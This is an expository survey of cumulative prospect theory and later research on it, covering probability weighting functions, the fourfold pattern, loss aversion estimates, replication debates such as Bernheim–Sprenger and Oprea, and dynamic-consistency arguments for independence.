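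Separate capacities for gains and losses also solve the problem that Schmeidler's model has with ambiguous losses. If each colour in the unknown two-colour urn has a capacity of 0.4 for both gains and losses, a bet that loses one unit of utility on red is worth −0.4, compared with −0.5 for the same bet on the known urn. The person then avoids unknown odds for gains and seeks them for losses, as people tend to.

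### The part of independence that survives

Cumulative prospect theory satisfies the comonotonic sure-thing principle, as rank-dependent utility does, because a state's weight depends only on whether it brings a gain or a loss and on which states are more extreme in the same direction. The appendix to the 1992 paper adds a condition called double matching, which requires two acts to be equally good if their gain parts are equally good and their loss parts are equally good. Suppose a person's choices among pure gains and their choices among pure losses each follow the rank-based formula. Tversky and Kahneman prove that, given the usual ordering and continuity conditions, this person follows cumulative prospect theory for all acts exactly when their choices satisfy the comonotonic principle and double matching.

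What the theory gives up, compared with Schmeidler's model, is the comparison of trade-offs across zero. Wakker and Tversky (1993), in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, give an example with a biased coin. The values in the table are for a person who values each dollar equally and gives heads a capacity of 0.4 for gains and tails a capacity of 0.35 for losses:

| Chosen bet (heads, tails) | Value | Rejected bet (heads, tails) | Value |
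|---|---|---|---|
| −$2, −$9 | −4.45 | −$4, −$6 | −4.70 |
| +$2, −$6 | −1.30 | +$4, −$9 | −1.55 |
| +$10, +$4 | 6.40 | +$12, +$2 | 6.00 |
| +$12, −$4 | 3.40 | +$10, −$2 | 3.30 |

This person accepts a loss of $9 instead of $6 on tails if the outcome on heads improves from −$4 to −$2, but not if it improves from $2 to $4, so the step from −$4 to −$2 seems to be worth more. However, they accept a win of $10 instead of $12 on heads if the outcome on tails improves from $2 to $4, but not if it improves from −$4 to −$2, so the step from $2 to $4 seems to be worth more. Heads has the better outcome in every bet, so the bets are all comonotonic and Schmeidler's model does not allow these choices. Cumulative prospect theory does, because heads has a weight of 0.65 for a loss and 0.4 for a gain, while tails has a weight of 0.35 for a loss and 0.6 for a gain.

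Wakker and Tversky turn this into an axiom. Expected utility requires trade-offs measured in one set of acts to agree with those measured in any other. Choquet expected utility requires this only when the acts being compared rank the states in the same order. Cumulative prospect theory requires it only when, in addition, no state brings a gain in one of these acts and a loss in another. This restricted consistency, together with ordering, continuity and a weaker form of double matching, is equivalent to the theory whenever some gambles mix real gains with real losses.

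Even the weaker form of double matching is unnecessary if there are at least three states and every improvement in an outcome makes an act better, but it is needed with two states. Suppose someone ranks bets on a coin by the sum of the two payments, but counts the payment on tails double when tails brings a gain and heads a loss. This person prefers losing $2 on heads and winning $2 on tails to winning $2 on heads and losing $2 on tails, although the two bets' gains are equally good on their own, and so are their losses. The person's trade-offs are consistent within every pattern of gains and losses, but no single pair of capacities fits all the patterns.

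R. Duncan Luce and Fishburn had derived nearly the same formula in 1991 from an axiom about receiving two gambles together. Tversky and Kahneman object that if receiving $10 and then another $10 is the same as receiving $20, this axiom implies that utility is proportional to money. Chateauneuf and Wakker later found a much simpler set of axioms for the theory when probabilities are known.

### The 1992 experiment

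Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. Each came for three one-hour sessions several days apart and received $25 regardless of their choices. The students considered 28 gambles with gains and 28 with losses. A computer showed each gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, with its expected value and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The computer then offered seven more amounts, closer to the point where the student had switched. The researchers took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused as the certainty equivalent. Asking for choices rather than prices avoids the inflated figures people often give when they name a selling price.

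The table compares the median certainty equivalents for four of the gambles with the expected money, and with the figures that the estimated curves imply:

| Gamble | Expected money | Median certainty equivalent | Implied by the estimated curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
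| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

People seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern. In their experiment with 25 students, for chances of 10% or less, 78% of choices about gains were risk seeking and 80% of choices about losses were risk averse. For chances of 50% or more, 88% of choices about gains were risk averse and 87% of choices about losses were risk seeking. The whole pattern appeared in the choices of 22 students.

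The pattern does not mean that some people are generally cautious and others generally bold. When gains were likely and losses unlikely, or the reverse, a student's caution about gains was almost unrelated to their caution about losses (the correlations averaged about 0.05). When both were likely, or both unlikely, students who were more cautious about gains tended to be less cautious about losses. These correlations come from noisy data, since certainty equivalents for the same gamble had a correlation of only 0.55 between sessions.

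Friedman and Savage, and later Markowitz, had used bends in the utility curve for money to explain why people are cautious about some risks and gamble on others. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, reply that this pattern appears over a wide range of payoffs, so it must come from how people weight probabilities. But the 1992 gambles only went up to $400, and tests of Markowitz's theory had found that people gamble less for gains as the sums grow.

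None of the students played any of the gambles for money. Tversky and Kahneman defend this by citing a study that Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran with students in Beijing, who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the Beijing students on average valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. The study found little risk aversion for likely gains, but the participants named selling prices, which may explain why their figures were generally higher. It therefore supports risk seeking for unlikely gains better than it supports the rest of the pattern.

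### The estimated curves and a long shot

For each student, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a value function of the form

v(x) = xᵃ for gains and −λ(−x)ᵇ for losses,

and a weighting function of the form

w(p) = pᵞ / (pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)^(1/γ),

with one γ for gains and another for losses. The median estimates were 0.88 for both a and b, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 and 0.69 for the γ of gains and of losses. An exponent of 0.88 is only a slight curvature. Loss aversion is large, and it does not affect any gamble in the table above, because λ multiplies the value of both the gamble and the sure loss.

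For the 5% chance of $100, with γ = 0.61, 0.05ᵞ is 0.161 and 0.95ᵞ is 0.969. Their sum, 1.130, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.222, so w⁺(0.05) = 0.161/1.222 = 0.132. The value of $100 is 100⁰·⁸⁸ = 57.5, so the gamble's value is 0.132 × 57.5 = 7.6. The sure amount with the same value is 7.6 raised to the power 1/0.88, or about $10, which is twice the gamble's expected payoff of $5. The overweighting of the 5% chance more than offsets the curvature of v, which would reduce the sure amount to $3.32 if the person used the plain probability.

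The students' median of $14 was higher still, so the fitted curve understates how much they valued this long shot. The estimates are also off for mixed gambles. The median student required a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, while the median parameters imply about $274. Tversky and Kahneman describe the fit as an approximation and suspect that the weights also depend on the number and spacing of the outcomes.

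Their most direct evidence for a reference point does not depend on fitting a curve. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning x. The median x that made the two equally good was $112, so it took an extra $62 of gain to make up for an extra $30 of loss. Tversky and Kahneman also added $70 to every fixed amount, so that students compared an even chance of winning $50 or $120 with an even chance of winning $20 or x. The median x was then $149, so an extra $29 made up for winning $30 less. Adding $70 does not change how the outcomes rank, so to fit both answers, rank-dependent utility over wealth would need a utility curve whose slope changes sharply within $70 of each student's present wealth.

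### The shape of the weighting function

With the weighting function estimated for gains, raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 10% adds 0.19 to its weight, raising it from 30% to 40% adds 0.05, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.29. The curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle, and it lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for larger ones. Tversky and Kahneman explain this shape by the same principle as the value function, that people notice a change less the further it is from a boundary. Probability has two boundaries, impossibility and certainty.

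Tversky and Wakker state this shape in a way that does not depend on a formula. Apart from exceptions near the opposite boundary, an interval of probability has at least as much weight when it starts at zero, or ends at one, as when it lies in between:

w(q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p) and 1 − w(1 − q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p).

They also translate the inequalities into choices. Allais's choices of A and D are a case of the upper inequality, and so are the money managers' choices about the Dow Jones index. For the lower inequality, suppose someone turns down a sure $40 in favour of a 60% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $40. If 5 percentage points of probability then move from $40 to $100 in both options, the sure $40 becomes a 95% chance of $40 and a 5% chance of $100, and the gamble becomes a 65% chance of $100. Many people now prefer the first option. The shift is the same in both options, so under expected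 utility it cannot change the choice. With the 1992 estimates, it adds a weight of 0.132 to the $100 prize in the first option and only 0.029 in the second. The value function cannot explain the change in preference, since the same extra value, v(100) − v(40), multiplies both weights.

The 1992 formula has a convenient shape but no axioms of its own. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different one from a condition on choices:

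w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)ᵅ), with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose that $10,000 for sure is as good to you as a ½ chance of $30,000, and that a ½ chance of $10,000 is as good as a 1/6 chance of $30,000. Prelec's condition, compound invariance, requires a matching pattern when these probabilities are squared. If x for sure is as good to you as a ¼ chance of $30,000, then a ¼ chance of x must be as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. His weighting function w satisfies this because squaring p doubles −ln p, which multiplies −ln w(p) by 2ᵅ for every p.

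Prelec's function crosses the diagonal at 1/e (about 0.37) for every α, because −ln p is 1 there and any power of 1 is 1. The 1992 curves cross at 0.34 for gains and 0.38 for losses, and the two formulas are hard to tell apart for moderate probabilities. With α = 0.65, Prelec's weight for a 5% chance is 0.130, compared with 0.132 on the 1992 curve for gains.

The 1992 formula and Prelec's differ at tiny probabilities. In the 1992 formula, doubling a very small chance multiplies its weight by about 1.53, however small the chance is. In Prelec's, the factor falls towards 1 as the chance gets smaller, and for one in a million it is about 1.20. With the 1992 value function, $30,000 is worth 1.43 times as much as $20,000. A person with Prelec's weights would therefore prefer one chance in a million of $30,000 to two chances in a million of $20,000, while a person with the 1992 weights would prefer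 the latter. Prelec thinks that two chances in a million feel no different from one, which is the limiting case of the common ratio effect.

His function also implies that people gamble on long shots. If v is a power function with exponent a, a person prefers a chance p of a gain to receiving the gamble's expected value for certain when (−ln p)ᵅ is less than a × (−ln p). However small a is, this holds for small enough p. With a = 0.88 and α = 0.65, it holds for p below about 24%.

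*An experimental test of reduction invariance* (Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao, 2016) tested a simpler condition that Luce had shown to characterise Prelec's functions, and the data supported it. The evidence was mixed on whether people treat a multi-stage gamble as equivalent to the single-stage gamble with the same odds.

### Betting on what one knows

For acts that bring only gains, cumulative prospect theory is the same as Choquet expected utility, so the capacity that fitted Ellsberg's three-colour urn still fits it. Tversky and Kahneman treated Ellsberg's choices as one example of a more general pattern they called source dependence. A source is a group of events that come from the same mechanism, such as draws from one urn, the weather in one city or the results of football games. A person may give events from one source higher capacities than equally likely events from another, and better-known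 odds are only one possible reason.

In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) studied 23 students who knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse. The students forecast state results in the 1988 presidential election and the winners of football games, and gave the probability that each forecast was right. They then ranked three bets with the same stated probability of winning, from most to least preferred: one on a forecast in their strong subject, one on a forecast in their weak subject, and one on a draw from a box of numbered chips. The average rank was 1.64 for the strong subject, 2.12 for the box and 2.23 for the weak subject.

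Ambiguity aversion would favor the draw from the box, because its odds are exact and those of a forecast are a guess. The students' bets on their strong subject would also have won less often than the box, 60% of the time compared with 69%, because the students were overconfident, especially in that subject. To explain the preference, Heath and Tversky suggest that people expect credit for being right about something they know and blame for being wrong about something they don't.

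Stated probabilities can be biased, so Heath and Tversky also ran a test that did not use them. They asked 68 students to price bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some statements were about familiar matters, such as whether the air distance from San Francisco to New York is more than 2,500 miles, and others were about unfamiliar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok. Other students priced bets on the opposite statements. Under expected utility with utility linear in money, a bet and its opposite should be worth $15 together, or $7.50 on average. The average price was $7.12 for the familiar bets and $5.96 for the unfamiliar ones. The students preferred to bet on familiar questions whichever side they were offered, which additive probabilities cannot explain. In cumulative prospect theory, this means that W⁺(E) + W⁺(not E) is higher for familiar events.

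Measuring a capacity separately for every event takes a lot of work. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues simplify the task in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (2010) by assuming that a person has ordinary probabilities within each source of uncertainty, such as an urn, but weights them differently for different sources. The weight of an event E from source s is then W(E) = wₛ(P(E)). They gave 67 students bets of up to €25 on two urns of eight balls. One urn held one ball of each of eight colours, and the other held the same colours in unknown proportions. The students treated the colours within each urn as interchangeable, so each colour has a probability of 1/8 in both. With one winning colour the median weight was 0.19 for both urns, but with seven it was 0.94 for the known urn and 0.82 for the unknown one.

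The function for the unknown urn is thus flatter as well as lower, which means that people respond less to differences in likelihood when the odds are vague. *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, an article on a series of similar studies, also reports that people are less sensitive to uncertainty than to risk, and treats this as separate from ambiguity aversion. The professional options traders in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights* (Fox, Rogers and Tversky, 1996) were an extreme case, because they priced gambles with known chances at their expected money, as if w were linear. But when the payoff depended on future share prices, an event affected the traders' prices more if it made a payoff possible or certain than if it only made one more likely. Since the traders weighted known chances linearly, Fox and colleagues attribute this pattern to their judgements of probability.

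Using different capacities for different sources can account for all of these choices, but it does not predict which source a person will favour. There is also evidence that the preference depends on what people compare. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) found ambiguity aversion when people evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but it seemed to disappear when each person evaluated only one. A capacity is assigned to an event, so it should not depend on whether people are also considering another bet.

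## Replications of prospect theory and challenges to it

Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on small samples of 64 to 141 people per question, mostly students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They updated the sums of money and had everyone answer every question.

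### The 1979 questions in nineteen countries

With all countries pooled, the results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used as evidence against expected utility. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. Within single countries, 81% of the possible effects were significant and in the original direction. This rate varied much more across questions (15% to 100%) than across countries (69% to 94%).

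The result for the fourth question did not replicate, because the answers split 51% to 49% in the replication, whereas a majority chose the larger prize in 1979. This question is the half of the common ratio problem with scaled-down probabilities, and random error alone can produce an even split.

The replication shows that the choice patterns are real and widespread, but it provides little evidence about the formula. None of the 1979 questions has more than two nonzero outcomes, so the separate weights of the 1979 theory fit the answers about as well as the rank-dependent weights of the 1992 version. Kahneman and Tversky also picked questions that bring out the effects, which few of the combinations in Echenique and Tserenjigmid's simulations do. The majority's pattern of choices need not describe any one person. Ruggeri and colleagues mention an earlier replication that tested nine of the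 patterns on the same people, none of whom showed all nine.

### A direct test of rank

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested the feature that separates the 1992 theory from the 1979 one. Take a lottery with a 40% chance of $30, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. Raise the $24 to $29, and ask how far the $18 can fall before you would rather have the original lottery back. Bernheim and Sprenger call this amount, k, the equalising reduction. If utility is roughly linear over such small changes, then

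5 × (weight of the $24) = k × (weight of the $18),

so k measures the ratio of the two weights.

Now replace the $30 with $23. The probabilities stay the same, and so do the $24 and the $18, but the $24 is now the best outcome instead of the middle one. On the 1992 curves its weight rises from 0.16 to 0.32, while the weight of the $18 stays at 0.47, so the reduction should nearly double. If the third outcome drops below $18 instead, the weight of the $18 falls to 0.16 and the reduction should be larger still. Under expected utility, or with a separate weight for each probability, the third outcome makes no difference. The table compares the reductions that the 1992 curves imply with the average ones in the original experiment and in a 2021 repeat:

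| Third outcome (40% chance) | Implied by the 1992 curves | Original experiment | 2021 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $24 | $1.67 | $4.34 | $4.35 |
| Between $18 and $24 | $3.22 | $4.32 | $4.27 |
| Below $18 | about $9.40 | not tested | $4.25 |

Across three sets of probabilities, moving the third outcome past the $24 changed the reductions by between −3% and +3%. Curves estimated from simple gambles, the conventional method, implied changes of 22% to 46%.

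A nearly linear weighting function would also produce flat results like these. Bernheim and Sprenger therefore used the same tasks to measure how the reductions responded when the probabilities changed but the ranks did not. The responses implied a clearly curved function, with an average slope 19% lower between probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. So the weights seemed to depend on probability but not on rank, as in the 1979 formula.

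That formula has the dominance problem, which Bernheim and Sprenger also tested. They split one prize into two slightly different prizes, each with half the chance. With separate weights, the lottery's value should jump up after the split, while with rank-dependent weights it should barely change. People valued the split lottery clearly less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with many outcomes because such lotteries are harder to understand, and that the appeal of a sure thing is an extreme case of this.

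### The defence of rank dependence

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, reply that the experiment recorded participants' shortcuts rather than their preferences. Each participant answered 980 questions about nearly identical lotteries, usually with little more at stake than a 30% chance of a few extra dollars. The third outcome was the same in both options and always appeared in the left-hand column, so participants could easily learn to ignore it, and anyone who did would show no effect of rank.

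Abdellaoui and colleagues give the same explanation for the 1994 experiment in which Wakker, Erev and Weber failed to find rank dependence. In 1997 Weber and Kirsner had people price lotteries of this kind one at a time, which leaves nothing to cancel, and found rank dependence.

The defence also shows that weighting each probability separately can value a lottery far above its largest prize. Suppose a lottery has a 1% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of each of 99 prizes, all within a tenth of a cent of $1. Applying the 1992 curves to each probability separately gives the 99 prizes a total weight of about 5.5 and values the lottery at $6.90.

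Bernheim and Sprenger had foreseen the objection about the shared outcome. In a second experiment, they raised one outcome by $4 and reduced both of the others, so the options had no outcome in common. They again found no rank dependence. *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger, 2022) repeated the test with 697 people in seven conditions, six of which replaced 585 small choices with nine decisions. Participants practised by drawing from the lottery 18 times. Some tasks changed the third outcome by $1 between the options so that participants could not cancel it out, and some conditions multiplied the amounts by four or sixteen.

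Averaged over all seven conditions, the reductions for the three positions of the third outcome differed by at most about 3%. A few individual conditions showed larger gaps. One, of about 15%, was in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Another, of about 18%, was in the predicted direction but far smaller than the roughly threefold difference the theory implies. Bernheim and colleagues argue that fatigue and low stakes cannot explain the result, since participants in the original tasks responded to changes in probability in the usual way. But the sixteenfold amounts were hypothetical, and all seven conditions used the same three probabilities.

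In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker argues that their experiments captured only well-known heuristics. Bernheim and Sprenger replied in 2023, and in a 2024 note Wakker accused them of fallacies and miscitations.

Part of the disagreement is over what should count as a preference. The 1979 version of prospect theory included an editing operation in which people ignore outcomes that the lotteries share. If people do this when they compare lotteries but not when they price them, their weights depend on the task, and no formula that gives each lottery a fixed value can be right for both tasks. Weighting each probability separately is not an attractive replacement, however, because it predicts dominance violations in the opposite direction to the ones people commit.

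### How much more losses count

Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles. The average was 1.96 (95% interval 1.82 to 2.10), a little below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. Few features of the studies' designs made much difference to the average.

The meaning of a loss aversion estimate depends on how loss aversion is defined. Ert and Erev concluded in 2013 that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* objects that Ert and Erev used the 1979 definition, under which loss-averse people turn down an even chance of winning or losing the same sum. In the 1992 theory, people can turn down this bet for other reasons. Someone with the 1992 probability weights and no loss aversion (λ = 1) would still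 need a possible gain of about $109 to accept an even chance of losing $100. The 1992 theory defines loss aversion as the kink in the value function at the reference point, so experimenters have to separate it from the probability weights and from the curvature on either side.

Another challenge is that measured loss aversion may depend on the range of bets people see. In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart varied the ranges of possible gains and losses. People seemed loss averse when the largest gain was twice the largest loss, but the effect disappeared when the two were equal and reversed when the largest loss was higher. One explanation is that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have recently seen, so a $12 gain looks small next to gains of up to $40. Critics replied that people in different conditions had chosen among different lotteries, so the comparison could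 not show that loss aversion itself had changed.

*Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* reviews the evidence against loss aversion as a fundamental regularity, and contrasts theories that treat it as a stable trait with theories that treat it as a response to circumstances. The meta-analysis cannot be used to choose between these views, because it averages over the bets that experimenters chose to offer. If the range of bets affects measured loss aversion, a different set of bets would have given a different average.

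### The same patterns without risk

Prospect theory's curves might describe how people handle difficult calculations and have little to do with risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this idea with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 hold nothing. If the set is a lottery, you receive the contents of one box opened at random. If it is a "deterministic mirror", you receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of simpler options. A mirror has only one correct value, so any other answer is a mistake that costs the participant money.

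The mirrors produced the fourfold pattern about as strongly as the lotteries did. People overvalued the set with 10 boxes of $25, undervalued the set with 90, and did the reverse when the boxes held losses. They also seemed loss averse. A mirror with 50 boxes of −$10 and 50 boxes of $X makes a profit whenever X is above 10, but people required a larger X before they would accept it. Those who deviated most with mirrors tended to deviate most with lotteries too. Oprea concludes that the patterns largely reflect how hard it is to value complicated objects, rather than people's tastes for risk or loss.

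Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu replied in 2025 that Oprea's experiment had confused its participants. Each person answered four multiple-choice comprehension questions about lotteries and four about mirrors, and 75% made at least one error. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was its exact value, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of the participants gave incoherent valuations, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. For example, some valued a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25.

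Confusion can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose valuations can run from $0 to $25, and one person in five answers at random, giving $12.50 on average. If everyone else is exactly right, the average valuation is $4.50 for the mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for the one worth $22.50. This looks like overweighting of small chances and underweighting of large ones. The median valuations are still correct.

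In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea shows that the disagreement comes from the choice between means and medians. Even among people who made no errors on the comprehension questions, mean valuations of mirrors differed significantly from the correct ones in the direction of prospect theory in every task. About three-quarters of all deviations went in that direction. Oprea also points out that the comprehension questions were meant to teach. Participants had to correct each error before continuing, and the error rate on mirrors fell by more than half over the course of the questions. People who made more errors also deviated more with lotteries, which they would not do if their only problem were mistaking mirrors for lotteries.

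The direction of the deviations is weak evidence, because on a scale from $0 to $25 most wrong values for a $2.50 mirror are too high. In a short reply to the blog post, Oprea accepts that careless answers can produce the pattern and says that the mirrors were designed to measure exactly this kind of behaviour. It is still unclear how much of the pattern in earlier, simpler experiments came from careless answers, but their much lower rate of incoherent valuations suggests that carelessness explains less of it there.

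Direct choices also help to answer this, because random answers cannot create a majority in either direction when people choose between a sure $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25. Wu ran such an experiment with both lotteries and mirrors. With lotteries, only about half of the participants took the unlikely gain, but more took it than took the likely gain. With mirrors there was no such difference. In a revised abstract, circulated as *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the four critics also attribute the correlation between lotteries and mirrors to noise. Someone who answers carelessly in one part of an experiment probably does so in the other.

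Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can show the patterns but disputes that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were rational, and wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not confine the patterns to risk, since they derived the value function from general principles of perception, such as how people sense changes in brightness or temperature. Finding the same distortions in riskless valuations therefore supports their account.

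Wakker traces the confusion partly to a footnote in which Oprea reserves the word "preferences" for rankings that reflect a person's welfare. Economists usually use the word for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal. In a short reply, Oprea largely agrees with Wakker about the theory. Oprea writes that prospect theory describes real patterns, and that the experiment supports one of two long-standing interpretations of them, namely that they come from mental shortcuts.

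Riskless choices do not always fit Wakker's argument. In *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019) did not find the reflection between gains and losses that prospect theory predicts for riskless choices. Economists also disagree about how to recognise a mistake in such data. In 2026 Bernheim and co-authors tested whether people's stated uncertainty about a choice reliably indicates that they could improve it, and *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* responds to their results.

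### Weighting as noisy perception

If the distortions are general, they may start with how people represent a probability. Several theories assume that the brain registers a probability as a noisy signal and then makes its best guess about the true value. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) combines these theories in one model and shows that the average error of the best guess has three parts.

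The first type of error arises because probabilities cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1. Suppose an event is impossible, its signal reads exactly 0, and signals are typically off by 10 percentage points. The best guess averages only over the possible values above 0, which gives about 8%. This error pushes guesses inwards from both ends, as the weighting function does. But it is largest at 0 and 1, where people make almost no error, so it cannot be the main cause of the function's shape.

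The second part arises if signals are more precise near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Suppose the brain registers the logarithm of the odds with a typical error of 1. For a 10% chance, this logarithm is about −2.2, so the signal is compatible with values from about −3.2 to −1.2, or chances from about 4% to 23%. These two chances average 14%, so a 10% chance seems larger than it is. By the same reasoning, a 90% chance seems like 86% and a 0.1% chance like 0.15%, so the error almost disappears near the ends. Tong and colleagues prove that if errors vanish at the ends, the weighting function has its familiar shape only if precision is highest near 0 and 1.

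The third part is a bias towards the probabilities a person expects to encounter. To test it, Tong and colleagues showed 26 people clouds of black and white dots and asked them to estimate the percentage of one colour. The true percentages clustered around two values, and people's estimates were biased towards both. The precision of their signals still peaked near 0 and 1. If people judge lotteries in the same way, a weighting function estimated in one experiment partly reflects the probabilities the experimenter used.

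Tong and colleagues also fitted the model to existing data without assuming where precision is highest. The data covered 86 people's estimates of dots, 75 people's valuations of gambles, and 187,150 choices between gambles by 153 people. In all three, the fitted precision was highest near 0 and 1, and the model predicted new data better than fixed curves such as Prelec's. Because the dot estimates involve neither money nor risk, they support Wakker's claim that the distortion is general.

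The model does not settle the dispute over whether decision weights depend on rank. Its gambles have only two outcomes, so one weight for the chance of the first outcome determines both decision weights. With three or more outcomes, a theory of perception also has to specify which probability a person perceives. If people perceive the chance of each outcome separately, the theory gives the separate weights of 1979 prospect theory, which allow violations of dominance. If they perceive the chance of getting at least a certain amount, it gives Quiggin's rule. The model also takes the value function as given, so it does not explain loss aversion.

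### Models trained on thousands of gambles

Most of these comparisons use a few dozen gambles that the experimenters selected. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, collected choices for roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to predict the choices and restricted each network to the form of a particular theory. One network could learn any utility curve but had to use the stated probabilities, as in expected utility. Another could also learn a probability weighting function. They could therefore compare the theories without first committing to formulas such as Tversky and Kahneman's.

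The learned curves resembled the ones theorists had drawn by hand, and a network with a weighting function predicted choices better than one without. But the best predictions came from a network that could value a gamble differently depending on the other gamble on offer. This is impossible in any theory that assigns each lottery one value, including expected utility, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory with a fixed reference point. The network's advantage became clear only with thousands of gambles. With small samples, the restricted theories predict better, because a flexible network fits the noise. Part of prospect theory's good record in ordinary experiments may therefore be due to the small size of those experiments.

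Peterson and colleagues then looked for a simpler model that predicts almost as well. Their model has two utility curves and two weighting functions, and the pair of gambles on offer determines how much each one counts. Under this model, people can come close to expected utility in some choices and distort the probabilities heavily in others. They could also ignore a shared outcome in Bernheim and Sprenger's comparisons and still respond to its rank when pricing a single lottery.

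## Whether departures from independence can be rational

Kahneman and Tversky regarded departures from expected utility as errors, while Allais thought sensible people would depart from it. One defence of independence is that a lottery's outcomes exclude each other. Another concerns people who have to make several choices in a row.

### The common ratio problem in two stages

Suppose a quarter of the balls in an urn are white, and someone draws one. You get nothing unless it is white, in which case you choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. Planning to take the sure sum gives you a 25% chance of 3,000 overall, and planning to take the gamble gives you a 20% chance of 4,000. These are the scaled-down lotteries from Kahneman and Tversky's problem, so a person with the usual preferences plans to take the gamble. But once the white ball has appeared, the options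 are the original ones, and the same person takes the sure 3,000. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, which means no longer wanting to carry out the plan you thought best at the start.

A trader can make money from someone whose utility is linear in money and who weights probabilities with the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992. Suppose this person holds a ticket that pays 3,000 if the ball is white, which has a 25% chance. The ticket is worth 872 to them. Before the draw, the trader offers to replace the 3,000 with an 80% chance of 4,000 for a fee of 100. They accept, because the ticket would then give a 20% chance of 4,000, which is worth 1,043 to them, or 171 more. If the ball is white, they hold an 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 2,430 to them. The trader offers to change this back into a sure 3,000 for a fee of 500, and they accept again because they would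 be left with 2,500.

They end up with 2,400 if the ball is white and lose 100 if it is not. If they had refused both trades, they would have had 3,000 or nothing, so they are worse off either way. For someone who ranks lotteries by expected utility, the first swap is worth a quarter as much, in utility, as the same swap after a white ball. Someone like this who wants to make the swap before the draw therefore doesn't want to reverse it afterwards.

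Few people will meet a trader who knows their preferences this well, so the practical danger is small. The more serious complaint is that this person ranks the same two plans differently before and after the draw, although they knew all along that the white ball could be drawn.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs three assumptions about how a person behaves in a decision tree, which is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order in which they occur:

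- Consequentialism: at each point, the choice depends only on what can still happen, and not on past risks, missed payoffs or earlier plans.
- Dynamic consistency: the person carries out the plan that they thought best at the start.
- Reduction: two plans are equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities.

Independence follows from consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction. Suppose someone prefers P to Q, and consider a decision tree that leads to a choice between P and Q with probability a and to R otherwise. By consequentialism, they choose P if they reach the choice. By dynamic consistency, they must therefore have started out preferring the plan of choosing P to the plan of choosing Q. By reduction, the plan of choosing P is as good as the lottery aP + (1 − a)R, and the plan of choosing Q is as good as aQ + (1 − a)R. So they prefer the first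 lottery to the second, as independence requires.

The best-known theorem of this kind is in Hammond's (1988) *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, which groups the assumptions differently. Hammond assumes that people choose the same way at a decision whether it stands alone or is part of a larger decision tree, and that the results of their behaviour depend only on which consequences the tree makes available. Adding a continuity condition gives expected utility.

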